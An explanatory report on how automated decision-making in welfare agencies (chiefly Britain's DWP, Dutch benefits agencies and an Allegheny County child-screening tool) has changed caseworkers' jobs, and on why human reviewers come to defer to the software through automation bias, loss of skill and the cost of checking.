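# Human supervisors in automated welfare systems: how their work changes and why they come to defer to the software

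## What are automated welfare systems, and where do people supervise them?

Automated welfare systems are computer programs that public agencies use to run benefits. They determine who qualifies and how much to pay, flag claims for review, and sort jobseekers by the help they seem to need. Agencies usually have officials check the programs' output.

A welfare agency makes many kinds of decision about the same person. It decides whether they meet the conditions for a benefit (eligibility) and how much they receive. It can impose a sanction, which is a cut in payment as a penalty for something like a missed appointment. If it concludes that it paid too much, it can recover the difference as a debt. It also chooses which claims to check for fraud and which jobseekers get a course or an adviser's time. In Britain most of these decisions fall to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which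 serves around 23 million people and spent £309.5 billion on welfare payments in 2025-26, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation*. Officials cannot look at every payment at that scale.

Automated decision-making usually means that software makes a decision about a person or largely settles it. In decision support, software gives a score or recommendation to an official who formally decides. People draw the boundary between the two in different places. DWP's *Personal information charter* defines an automated decision as one "made without any human involvement", while Counsel's *Good decision making*, written for barristers, also counts decisions in which a person has some input. Under DWP's definition, a single click by an official means a decision is not automated, whatever the official looked at before clicking.

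### Rules, matches, scores and text

The simplest kind of system applies fixed rules and makes no predictions. Programmers turn the regulations into instructions, and the same facts always give the same answer. Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, falls by 55p for each pound of take-home pay above any allowance, so a claimant with no allowance who takes home £600 loses £330 of benefit. The system makes mistakes when programmers code a rule badly or when the facts entered are false or missing, and it makes the same mistake for everyone in the same position.

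Data matching compares two records about one person and reports a difference. According to IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?* (2026), a 2025 Act lets the DWP require banks to supply information that helps it verify eligibility, though the checks do not give it full bank statements. A match can show that an account holds more than the savings limit, but somebody still has to ask whose money it is and why it is there.

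Profiling sorts people into categories by statistical prediction. Developers train a model on old cases, and the model then scores each new case by its resemblance to the ones that turned out badly. An employment service might score the risk of long-term unemployment. The DWP scores requests for advances, which are loans against a claimant's first Universal Credit payment. Counsel reports that the DWP's model learned from past fraudulent requests and flags people whose score exceeds a threshold so that staff can review them. Whoever chooses the threshold also determines the workload of reviewers, meaning any officials whose task is to check the software's output. A lower threshold catches more fraud but delays more honest people.

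Language-model assistants are the newest kind, and they produce text, such as a summary of a file or a draft letter. Horton (2026) reports in *DWP benefits AI tool wins Civil Service innovation challenge* that Marlon Woodley, a DWP official, won a civil service competition in May 2026 with a proposal for a casework assistant. The prize was £50,000 of technical support, so the assistant is not yet a product. A summary is more awkward to check than a score because the reviewer has to read the file to know what was left out, which is the work the summary should have saved.

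### One claim, from application to appeal

Dana is an invented claimant. She is 29, rents a flat alone, works part-time and already receives a disability benefit. She applies for Universal Credit online, and software calculates her award from her answers.

The online form is the first place where an error can go unnoticed. Claimants under 35 face a lower limit on help with rent unless they receive certain disability benefits. *You reap what you code* (2023), by the charity Child Poverty Action Group, found that the form did not ask about such exemptions, so claimants had to know the rule and raise it themselves. Dana doesn't know the rule. A caseworker, an official who deals with individual claims, may spot the gap while checking her identity and tenancy, but nothing prompts the caseworker to look. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) also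 found that the DWP's systems do not let staff see everything the department holds about a claimant.

Dana's first payment is weeks away, so she asks for an advance. The model scores her request, and a caseworker reviews it only if the score is high. After the review, the caseworker either pays the advance or refuses it.

From then on, Dana's employer reports her pay to the tax authority, and each month the software applies the 55p rule and pays the award without anyone having to act. A caseworker can step in if Dana disputes the figures or a data match finds a discrepancy. A work coach, the official who meets her at the jobcentre, sets what she must do to find more work and can refer a missed appointment to another official, who decides whether to impose a sanction.

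Suppose the department now suspends her payments because of a doubt about the claim. How much a person considers such a decision is disputed. In a legal letter that Public Law Project (2024) released, the organisation bringing the complaint argued that the number of suspensions suggested caseworkers played no meaningful part in some of them. The DWP has said publicly that a human is involved before it makes decisions on Universal Credit payments. The number of suspensions alone cannot settle this, because a very high number could mean that nobody looked or that somebody looked at each one for a few seconds.

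Later, the department picks Dana's claim for a Targeted Case Review to check whether her existing award is right. These reviews are meant to find overpayments, underpayments and fraud, according to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*. An agent goes through her documents and can leave the award alone, correct it, or find an overpayment that she must repay.

If Dana disagrees with a decision, she can ask the department to reconsider, and a second official will look at the case. After that, she can appeal to an independent tribunal. After 13 months, a claimant can start a revision only on specific grounds, according to CPAG's chapter on how the department communicates decisions. Judges have repeatedly criticised decision letters for omitting basic information, such as which earlier decision has changed and from what date.

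Many people could therefore have corrected Dana's rent. Most of them review a claim because software has flagged it or the claimant has complained, and an underpayment that Dana doesn't know about triggers neither.

### Where the person stands

Some officials approve every decision. For Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their work, the DWP uses a tool that matches the medical condition on a claim and then registers the claim automatically. A human agent reviews the case and makes the final decision, according to GB News' *DWP explains how new AI tool will make decisions*. The tool had handled more than 780,000 cases since July 2020 and saved 42,500 working hours. The saving is a little over three minutes a case, which seems more likely to come from less typing than from less deliberation. The department insists that agents do not simply accept the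 tool's result, but testing that would require a record of how often they change it.

Other officials monitor a process and step in on exceptions, as with the advances model. Peter Schofield, the DWP's most senior official, wrote to Parliament's spending watchdog, the Public Accounts Committee, after a hearing on 4 December 2025. In the letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025) reported that agents had rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests after review over three years, directly saving less than £5 million. He did not say how many flagged requests agents went on to pay.

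That missing number could be large. The National Audit Office reports that the department found the model about three times better than a random sample at identifying fraud risk. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in fifty is fraudulent. Of every fifty requests the model flagged, three would then be fraudulent and 47 honest, so a reviewer may need to disagree with the model most of the time.

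A third group reviews aggregate results and does not work on live cases. This work, together with handling exceptions and appeals, makes up meta-level oversight, which means supervising how a system performs across many cases instead of deciding each one. It can reveal patterns that caseworkers could not see from their own cases. The DWP's fairness analysis for 2024-25 indicated that the advances model sent too many people aged 45 and over, and too many non-UK nationals, for review. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes the department's assessment that claimants aged 35 and over were more likely to be referred, even though those referrals were less likely to prove correct on human review. The DWP nonetheless judged it reasonable and proportionate to keep using the model.

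Aggregate review can also miss problems. The department lacked the data to test any of the nine characteristics protected by equality law except age. A referral also counts as "correct" only if the human reviewer decides it was. If reviewers tend to go along with the flag, the model will look more accurate than it is, and people who see only the totals won't be able to tell.

Deference means accepting the software's output without checking it independently, whether because of misplaced trust or because checking takes time and effort. Automation bias means following an output despite available evidence that it is wrong, or missing a problem because the software did not flag it. An override is a human decision that departs from the software's output, and the override rate is the share of outputs that people change.

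Dana's claim can illustrate all of these. A caseworker with a long queue who refuses her advance because of the flag, without opening the file, has deferred. One who opens the file, sees payslips that answer the suspicion and refuses anyway shows automation bias. So does one who notices her disability benefit but leaves the lower rent limit in place because the system raised no task. A caseworker who checks the file and pays her has overridden the model if the flag is a recommendation to refuse. If the flag only means that a caseworker should look at the claim, paying her is not an override, so an agency that counts overrides has to decide which meaning it uses.

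To calculate an override rate, an agency needs a log of every software output and the corresponding human decision. Some of the best such records come from child-protection screening, where a worker takes a report about a child, sees a risk score and decides whether to send an investigator. This report therefore draws on child-protection evidence later, although child protection is not benefit administration. A wrong screening decision can leave a child in danger or send investigators to a blameless family, while the immediate effect of a benefit error is financial, and an agency can repay money late. Because of these stakes, screening workers may study a score more carefully than a clerk with a queue of requests for advance payments would, or they may be more afraid to go against it.

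### The picture in 2026

*Automation in the welfare state* (Allhutter, 2025) describes how risk assessment and profiling now inform decisions about benefits and services across Europe. Britain's case is well documented, partly because members of Parliament often ask about it. In February 2026 the minister Andrew Western confirmed that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses automated decision-making in some areas. His answer, published on Parallel Parliament as *Social Security Benefits* (2026), says that claimants learn when an automated decision may have been made and how to ask for a human review. In another answer on the site in April, he added that generative AI does not currently help people directly to make claims. The department's charter states that it does not use AI "to replace human judgement to determine or deny a payment".

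In an October answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister wrote that the DWP does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The advances model does flag suspected fraud, but it sends the request to a caseworker. The answer is therefore accurate only with the word "directly", and much of the official position depends on the caseworker's involvement.

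Targeted Case Review involves the most people. The programme began in February 2022 with seven agents. The National Audit Office found that it involved 3,100 DWP staff by April 2024, and that a contractor was supplying about 2,600 more full-time equivalents by January 2025. Together they had reviewed 1.15 million claims by March 2025. In 2024-25 they found that 20% of the claims they reviewed were incorrect, compared with an expected 24%. In the random sample the department takes for its annual statistics, 24% of claims were also incorrect, so targeting appeared to do no better than chance. The comparison is rough, because the random sample counts errors as small as 10p while the reviews look for bigger ones. The department expects the programme to save £13.6 billion by March 2030, so it has reason to want a better way of choosing claims.

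IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the DWP was running a limited live test of an AI model that helps staff pick Universal Credit claims for review. The department said that staff would make all the decisions, while researchers warned that the model could put some claimants at a disadvantage. A year earlier, the National Audit Office had listed four models in development, including one to help detect and correct fraud and error in Universal Credit claims, which may well be the model in this test.

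A risk-based system assesses all Universal Credit claims older than six months and suggests a sample for review, according to a legal blog quoted in a thread on Rightsnet, a forum for welfare advisers. The thread's title, *'There will always be a human intervention'*, comes from a heavily redacted DWP data-protection assessment. The phrase doesn't specify what the human does or at which stage.

The stage matters, because by the time an agent finds a claim correct, the claimant may have spent months under review. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026) follows a 64-year-old claimant, "Jane", through repeated reviews. The first ran from August 2024 to July 2025 and ended with a demand for nearly £2,000. The next began less than three months later, although the Department for Work and Pensions is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews. The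 department apologised, then restarted that review in March 2026, despite her doctor's warning that the reviews were damaging her mental health. Another followed on 12 November. The account does not show whether software picked her claim. Many officials handled it, and the department ruled out further reviews only on the day that an independent examiner upheld her second complaint.

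## How has the caseworker's job changed as decisions moved into software?

In 1980 the American political scientist Michael Lipsky wrote about "street-level bureaucrats", the officials who deal with the public in person, such as welfare workers and police officers. They have substantial discretion, meaning freedom to choose among lawful decisions in a case. Rules cannot fully settle whether a particular applicant is fit for work, so officials have to judge, and they never have enough time to judge every case properly. They cope by developing routines for which questions to ask and which documents to accept without checking. Lipsky argued that these routines become the policy in practice, whatever the legislature intended.

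*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how the work of Dutch officials who decided individual cases changed as computers arrived. In student grants, one of its two cases, the change took about thirty years.

### The Dutch student grant

Before the mid-1960s, officials at the State Student Grants Department judged whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough, then decided how much to pay. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. They could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department, seeing a student arrive by car, might decide that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. The main check on these decisions was a superior's signature. Bovens and Zouridis call this kind of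 organisation a street-level bureaucracy, a term they take from Lipsky.

Computers were first used for clerical work, such as storing records and printing decisions. To print decisions from templates, the department needed a fixed set of decision types. It then needed a standard method for reaching those decisions, which required the same facts about every applicant. The growing number of applicants also pushed the department to standardise. By the early 1980s, the computer proposed a decision and the officer accepted or rejected it. The officer was still formally responsible but, according to Bovens and Zouridis, in practice merely pressed a button to accept.

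In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in great detail, and form processors replaced the officers. They typed in what students had written, and the computer made the decision and printed it. A person assessed the application only if the student lodged a formal objection. This is a screen-level bureaucracy, in which officials work through a computer that structures their decisions or makes them. The label covers two rather different jobs, since officers in the early 1980s could still reject the computer's decision, while form processors were not asked to review it.

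About ten years later the organisation changed again. Students were complaining, staff disliked work that had become repetitive, and the same person could appear in several unconnected systems. Applicants were also starting to enter their own data electronically, so the typing jobs began to disappear too. The remaining staff built and maintained the software, linked it to tax and municipal records, or answered questions at a help desk. Bovens and Zouridis call this a system-level bureaucracy.

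By then the discretion had moved to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who turned the statute into code and had to decide what its vague terms meant. An administrative court later rejected their reading of the rule on student travel expenses. An officer who misread the rule would have affected only his own cases, but the designers' mistake was built into the software and applied to everyone.

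The same shift explains the error in Dana's help with rent. Someone who never saw her file left the question about exemptions off the online form, and that choice mattered more to her claim than any other. Adding the question would also have helped every other claimant in her position, which no caseworker could have done.

Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to large agencies that handle thousands of cases under if-then rules, and made no claim about teaching, nursing or policing. They also thought the change had benefits, since software's decisions are not affected by things an official might notice, such as an applicant arriving by car. They cite a 2000 study by Groothuis and Svensson, which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where it supported only part of the decision, because officials relied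 on it too heavily. In a footnote, Bovens and Zouridis suggest that the screen-level bureaucracy may therefore be the worst of the three, which would mean that keeping an official at the screen is not always the cautious choice.

### What the authors revised in 2020

Two decades later, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens returned to the subject with newer Dutch cases in *Automated Discretion* (2020). They kept the main claim but changed the account of who has power inside the system.

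A child benefit case begins when a municipality registers a birth. The data go to the Social Insurance Bank, the agency that pays the benefit, where software prepares an application for the parents to check. In 2014 the software then decided 77% of cases. It sends the result to another agency, whose computers start preparing an application for a means-tested supplement. Several organisations contribute to one family's income, perhaps without any one official seeing the whole case.

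Agencies once commissioned one huge program, but now small teams of developers propose frequent changes and new links between systems. Data analysts have joined these teams and look for patterns, such as the kinds of case that carry a high risk of fraud. Ministers and senior managers still formally approve the teams' proposals, but Zouridis and colleagues found that the developers and analysts had considerable freedom and that political control over them was limited.

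The 2020 account also describes a larger role for officials than the authors did in 2002, when they listed human involvement in individual cases as "none" for a system-level bureaucracy. Civil servants still decided 23% of child benefit applications, either because the software had flagged possible fraud or because the case had an international aspect and the data were missing. The Dutch tax authority's computers decided about 90% of 11 million returns a year, leaving roughly 1.1 million for officials. Where the law is complex, officials can also influence the result through the information they enter.

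Caseworkers have much less say over which cases they get. The software, or an analyst who sets its parameters, sends some cases to a person and settles the others.

### The work left to people

Bovens and Zouridis expected three groups of staff to remain: the people who design the system and its rules, the managers who control production, and those who connect the system to the public, such as help-desk workers and the lawyers who handle objections. Dividing their list into tasks makes it more useful, because each task needs different information and powers. Together they make up most of meta-level oversight. The last column below generalises from a small number of agencies, and offices differ.

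| Task | Information | Skill | Authority | Do frontline staff usually have these? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring results | Outcomes across many cases, including those the software did not flag | Statistics and knowledge of the benefit | Access to records outside one's own caseload | Rarely, because they see only their own cases |
| Handling exceptions | The file, and the reason the software set the case aside | Investigation and legal judgement | Power to decide the case either way | Often the power and the file, less often the reason |
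| Answering objections | The facts, the rule and the calculation | Legal reasoning, and the ability to redo the calculation | Power to replace the decision | Specialists may; help-desk staff can mostly only explain |
| Correcting data | The origin of each entry, and who has copied it | Tracing records between systems | Power to change the original record | Sometimes for their own entries, seldom for another agency's |
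| Changing or stopping the system | The pattern of errors, and the rule as programmers coded it | Law and programming together | Control over the software | Almost never |

Monitoring is the furthest from traditional casework. *More than a digital system* (Giest and Klievink, 2022) examines how officials' roles changed in the Dutch childcare allowance, which later became the subject of a national scandal. A model scored applications for risk, and officials received the 100 with the highest scores. Any ranking has a top 100, however rare fraud is, so a place on the list did not show that fraud was likely. The officials also could not see which factors had raised a score. An official who checked the whole list and cleared 95 families would not know whether the model was poor or fraud was rare, and would know nothing about the application ranked 101st.

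These officials' formal duties had hardly changed. One team investigated organised fraud, while another still had the formal power to decide individual families' allowances. In practice, the second team began to presume that any case the system flagged was suspect, and expected parents to prove otherwise. Managers assumed that the old division of work still held, so they did not adjust staffing, training or guidance. Giest and Klievink rely heavily on testimony that officials and politicians gave under oath to a parliamentary inquiry. These witnesses had some reason to blame the software, though the Dutch data protection authority separately found that officials lacked access to the reasons for a score.

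Handling exceptions seems more like the old job, but the work varies greatly from one exception to another. When a child benefit claim is for a baby born abroad, the official may have to obtain and interpret a foreign document, but knows that information is missing. An official reviewing a fraud flag must be prepared to doubt it, and it is harder to know when the checking is finished because the file may look complete and the flag comes with no explanation.

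Officials who answer objections need to reconstruct how the software reached its decision. In the two Dutch systems that Zouridis and colleagues studied, the decision rules were almost untraceable. The programs had grown by additions over many years, and even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the administrative process. An official with full authority to replace a decision may therefore be unable to tell the citizen why the computer made it. Objections can also alert supervisors to a wider fault if somebody reviews them together.

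The same researchers found that staff could not always correct data. When an agency had recorded a decision as a code and then withdrew it, staff could not delete the code and could only add a note that it was wrong. Other agencies may have acted on the entry by then. *Surveillance, Discretion and Governance in Automated Welfare* (Well, Currie and Stewart) describes a Dutch family whom one agency charged for three months of elder care that they had not received. A judge ruled that the agency was not at fault because it had acted on information that another body sent automatically. The official who hears the complaint in such a case may believe the family but have no power to change the record that caused the charge.

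Hardly anyone who handles cases can change or stop the software. At the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers works in a separate building and periodically sends managers proposals for improvements. Caseworkers at the childcare allowance office had no such way to propose changes, and Giest and Klievink found that even the experts there had no effective way to report what the system was doing. After Michigan's unemployment system produced false fraud accusations, the state legislature required officials to make fraud findings manually.

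### Fewer hours per case

Agencies automate for several reasons, including speed and equal treatment, but they save money mainly by using fewer staff hours per case. Automation also changes the work that fills the remaining hours. In a hypothetical office that receives 1,000 claims a month, 800 are easy and take 15 minutes each, while 200 are hard and take two hours each. Staff need 600 hours to process them all, an average of 36 minutes a claim. If software takes over the easy claims, it handles 80% of the cases, but staff still need 400 hours, two-thirds of the original total, and they spend all of that time on hard claims.

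Every claim that now reaches a person takes two hours. If managers keep budgeting 36 minutes a claim, they will provide 120 hours for 400 hours of work. Staff can then either let a queue build up or do less on each claim. Managers could make this mistake by carrying an old average forward, without deciding to lower standards.

Britain's National Audit Office reported in *Rolling out Universal Credit* (2018) that there were 154 claimants for each case manager, the official who administers claims, in March 2018. The Department for Work and Pensions forecast 919 by 2024-25, almost six times as many, and expected the cost per claim to fall from £699 to £173. If we assume for illustration that a case manager works 1,600 hours a year, the time available for each claimant falls from over ten hours a year to about one and three-quarters.

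The planned efficiencies were forecasts, and the auditors called them uncertain. The department had expected 90% of claimants to confirm their identity through the government's online tool, but only 38% succeeded. Many other processes were also still manual, so the National Audit Office concluded that the department would need more staff until automation improved. The department later estimated that Universal Credit saved £349 million in operating costs in 2022-23, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress in implementing Universal Credit* (2024). Because Universal Credit is replacing six benefits with one, some of that saving might have come without better software.

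When Michigan's unemployment agency introduced its new system, it laid off 432 people, about a third of its staff. The number who worked directly with customers fell from about 260 to 184, Giest and Klievink report. That accounts for only about 76 of the lost jobs. Many of the others seem to have involved checking claims, since Well and colleagues say the system replaced around 400 employees who had reviewed them. The state was short of money, so the software may not explain every layoff. Auditors found in 2016 that 89% of calls to the agency went unanswered. Some of the work later returned in a different form, as the agency hired people to check how staff used the system and brought in contractors to answer calls and resolve simple disputes.

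A shortage of staff can also change what officials do, without any new software. The National Audit Office's *Supporting people to work through jobcentres* (2025) reports that the DWP had 2,100 fewer work coaches than it thought it needed, a shortfall of 10.9%. When caseloads grew too high, managers at 57% of jobcentres reduced support for claimants at some point between September 2023 and November 2024, according to the National Audit Office's *Work coach shortage leads DWP to reduce support for Universal Credit claimants*. These figures are little evidence of how carefully anyone checks software, because work coaches mostly help people find jobs.

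These changes don't necessarily shrink the workforce. The DWP's Targeted Case Review has added several thousand staff, and Swedish municipalities have used the hours they saved to hold longer meetings with clients and handle more cases.

Australia explicitly divided the work between software and advisers. *Can Robots Understand Welfare?* (Considine, McGann and colleagues, 2022) analyses its plan to move most jobseekers to an online employment service from mid-2022 and reserve advisers for people with the most complex needs. Jobseekers would save travel time and might avoid some humiliating appointments, and the government could assign expensive staff where they seemed most useful.

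The plan depends on knowing who has complex needs. Australia's initial assessment relies on people disclosing matters such as mental illness, criminal convictions and domestic violence, which many do not do at first. Advisers used to discover these problems later, in face-to-face meetings that seemed routine, and move the person to a higher level of support. Jobseekers wrongly assigned to the online service have no such meetings, so Considine and colleagues expected these mistakes to become more permanent.

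### Where caseworkers still shape the result

Some frontline caseworkers have kept their discretion despite automation. In Ontario, Canada, caseworkers first decided what result they thought was right, then entered the inputs they had learned would make the welfare software produce it. Zouridis and colleagues cite a 2007 Dutch study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that officials in system-level bureaucracies also kept some freedom to interpret and choose, and that the technology had concealed this freedom instead of moving it elsewhere.

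A caseworker who uses discretion covertly, by adjusting an entry, may protect a claimant from a badly coded rule, or may act on a prejudice that nobody will notice. Either way, the log will show that the caseworker accepted the computer's result. An agency that counted overrides would therefore find none, and its programmers would not learn that the rule needed fixing. The caseworker also takes a personal risk, since managers can inspect computerised records at any time. Considine and colleagues argue that officials who know this tend to keep closer to the rules.

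Other systems rely on the official's judgement by design. Germany's ALLEGRO system, which job centres have used since 2014, calculates a means-tested unemployment benefit. Staff must first decide whether the claimant's home is of an appropriate size and value, and whether the people who live there support one another financially. They enter the answers, ALLEGRO calculates the award, and a member of staff verifies it, sometimes with a colleague. A head of department told Well and colleagues that there was "no end-to-end automation", then added "For now." Staff also decide on sanctions themselves.

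ALLEGRO therefore took over the arithmetic but left much of the casework to staff. A job centre employee said it greatly reduced frontline staff's workload. The evidence is thin, however, because Well and colleagues conducted only six interviews, in 2019, and the employment agency did not let them speak to its developers. Three interviewees worked for the administration and may not have felt free to criticise it. The two benefit recipients described problems with human discretion, saying that documents went missing and that job centre staff pressed them not to apply for support they were entitled to.

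## Why would a reviewer defer to a system they are there to check?

A caseworker who refuses Dana's advance because of a flag, without opening her file, may have seen so many flags that he no longer gives them much thought. Or he may doubt this flag but expect that proving it wrong would take more time than he can spare. The agency's log would look the same either way, but a training course that might help in the first case wouldn't help in the second.

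Psychologists have studied lapses of attention and misplaced trust for decades, mainly among pilots and industrial plant operators, but they know less about public offices. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024) examined 35 systematic reviews of AI in government and found that surprisingly little of this literature dealt with automation bias. Many common beliefs about reviewers in benefit offices therefore come from studies of cockpits and control rooms, where the work is rather different.

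### Lapses of attention

Researchers divide automation bias into two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to act because the software didn't prompt it, as when the caseworker leaves Dana's lower rent limit in place because no task appeared. A commission error is following a wrong instruction, either without checking it or despite evidence against it.

The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report for NASA. She had 80 students fly a simulated flight on a desktop computer. Their main job was to track a moving target with a joystick, which took constant attention. They also had to watch gauges and a map, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction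 for another six. Skitka had told the students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although the correct information was on their screens.

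The students thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith does not easily explain their deference. They made more errors of both kinds if they felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map. The evidence on trust is confusing because Skitka writes that the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations in her table imply the opposite.

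Students with the aid also did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who worked alone. The aid by itself was right on 88. A student who always obeyed it without checking the gauges could therefore have beaten the average unaided student and had more attention left for the joystick. Some of what looks like bias in this experiment may have been a reasonable way to divide limited attention.

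People often monitor a task less closely once it is automated, which researchers call "complacency". In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people are doing several things at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. They argue that automation bias depends on similar processes of attention. Both problems affect experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure complacency.

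If attention goes where it seems to be needed, an automated task that has gone well for months will get very little. Zerilli and colleagues note that the problem seems to worsen as automation improves. A reviewer who checks 200 correct awards in a row may come to think checking is pointless, and look at the next one without taking in what it shows. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that making plant operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Making benefit reviewers tick a box to confirm a check could fail in the same way.

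### Loss of skill

Bainbridge wrote about factories and power plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator took over when something went wrong. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has only watched for a year may no longer be good at running the plant. Yet operators usually have to take over because the process is behaving strangely, when they need more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, since people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have.

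A benefit claim is easier to check than a chemical reactor because it does not change while the reviewer thinks, and the reviewer can look up the regulations. But the reviewer has to suspect an error first. A caseworker who used to work out housing support by hand might see Dana's age and disability benefit together and remember the exemption, while a recruit who has only ever seen finished awards has no particular reason to connect them.

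Bainbridge called monitoring a computer's decisions an impossible task. If the computer decides faster than a person can, and takes more factors into account, nobody can check each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge "at some meta-level" whether the decisions seem acceptable. But if managers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should settle whether the computer is right.

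Checking the software's output is only sometimes impossible in welfare. Given enough time, a reviewer can redo a calculation that follows fixed rules. With a fraud score, the reviewer can only form a separate opinion of the claimant, because there is no such calculation to repeat. But supervisors have an advantage over industrial plant operators because they can wait to see how a large number of cases turn out.

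Automation does not always make people passive. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process back to manual.

### When checking costs more than it is worth

A reviewer can be alert, skilled and suspicious of the software and still accept its output. Checking takes effort, and most of the benefit goes to the claimant. A simple model compares what the reviewer stands to gain and lose, with everything measured in minutes of the reviewer's own time:

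**p × V > T + p × (W + B)**

p is the chance that a check will find an error, and V is the value to the reviewer of correcting one, whether from professional pride, concern for the claimant or credit from a manager. T is the value of the time the check takes. W is the burden of the paperwork needed to override the software, and B is the expected blame for doing so. The reviewer gives up T on every check but faces W and B only after finding an error and acting on it, so p multiplies them. The reviewer checks a case only if the left side is larger.

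The numbers below are invented for illustration. The reviewer would spend up to 120 minutes to correct an error, and a check takes 10 minutes. In the first row, the software is wrong in one case in ten, the reviewer is allowed enough time for the whole check, and overrides bring no paperwork or blame. Each of the other rows changes one thing.

| Situation | Chance of finding an error | Expected gain, after any paperwork | Cost of the check | Choice |
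|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 10 | 12 minutes | 10 minutes | Check |
| More accurate software | 1 in 20 | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | Accept |
| Allowance cut to 6 minutes, with each extra minute costing double | 1 in 10 | 12 minutes | 14 minutes | Accept |
| Each override needs a 30-minute written justification | 1 in 10 | 9 minutes | 10 minutes | Accept |

In the third row, the last four minutes of the check count double because they delay other cases and hurt the reviewer's figures. In the fourth, the justification reduces the value of each correction from 120 minutes to 90, and a tenth of 90 is 9. The risk of blame has the same effect, since a one-in-four chance that an override leads to a two-hour argument with a manager also reduces the value of a correction by 30 minutes on average.

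The reviewer's opinion of the software is equally accurate in every row. In the last two, the software has not changed at all.

More accurate software can let more errors through if it leads reviewers to stop checking. Suppose there are 1,000 cases and a check always finds any error. If the software makes 100 errors, the reviewer checks every case and corrects them all. If it makes 50, the reviewer stops checking and all 50 reach claimants. That saves about 167 hours of staff time, or 200 minutes for each error that gets through. An agency might willingly spend 200 minutes to stop a family losing its rent money, but not to correct an underpayment of 50p. Deference is therefore not always a mistake from the agency's point of view. But the reviewer decides whether to check based on an error's consequences for the reviewer, which may be much less serious than its consequences for the family.

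Real cases differ, and a sensible reviewer would treat them differently. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 claims look odd at a glance and contain half of the 50 errors. Each of those claims has a one in eight chance of containing an error, so checking it is worth 15 minutes and takes 10. The reviewer would check those 200 and accept the system's decision on the other 800. That catches 25 errors in a fifth of the time needed to check every claim, but it doesn't protect claimants whose errors look ordinary.

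The reviewer also has to guess p, usually from past checks. Someone who has stopped checking gets no new information, so if a software update doubles the error rate, they won't learn of it from their daily work. And p depends on the reviewer as well as the software. If the software is wrong in one case in ten but the reviewer now recognises only half of its errors, the chance of finding one falls to one in twenty, and checking is no longer worth the effort. The loss of skill that Bainbridge describes can therefore make it rational not to check.

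### Following a score that you don't believe

The best account of these pressures comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since 2016 the county has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses administrative records to score, from 1 to 20, how likely a child is to be placed outside the home within two years. A call screener runs the tool on each report and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. If the score is 18 or more, the county investigates unless the supervisor overrides it and explains why in writing.

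Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), and watched most of them at work. Few trusted the tool blindly. Most knew little about how it worked, because the county had withheld the details so that they could not manipulate its inputs. One screener compared using the tool to religious faith. One supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 on a second run, with no apparent change in the data.

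Staff sometimes followed a score against their own judgement. An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode mandatory investigations. Nobody knew of an official limit on overrides, but staff felt that in some months they had crossed an unspoken one. One supervisor described helping screeners with cases that had a high score but a minor allegation, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

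The written explanation added to the pressure. The tool's designers had meant it to make staff slow down and reflect, and it also let staff report scores that seemed wrong. Staff found it tedious and seldom heard back, and some of the replies they did get explained why the score had been right. Several stopped sending feedback, and staff believed that they now disagreed with the tool less often than before. In the terms of the model, the form made disagreeing take more effort, and the replies made that effort less worthwhile.

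Reviewers also faced pressure not to follow the tool. Caseworkers complained to supervisors about being sent on needless investigations, and Kawakami and colleagues watched one supervisor decide against investigating a case with a score of 13, partly to spare them. One screener guessed that the county would need at least 50% more caseworkers if the office simply followed the tool. Deferring is easier for a reviewer when the extra work falls on someone who cannot complain, and a claimant who wrongly loses a benefit is often in a weaker position to complain than a colleague.

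Interviews are weak evidence of how much reviewers defer to software, since few professionals like to admit that a computer changes their mind. One screener said that the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then saw the screener switch from recommending against an investigation to recommending one after seeing a high score. "I have to recommend it," the screener explained, although the score was below the mandatory level. This is only one decision, but it suggests that the interviews may understate the tool's influence.

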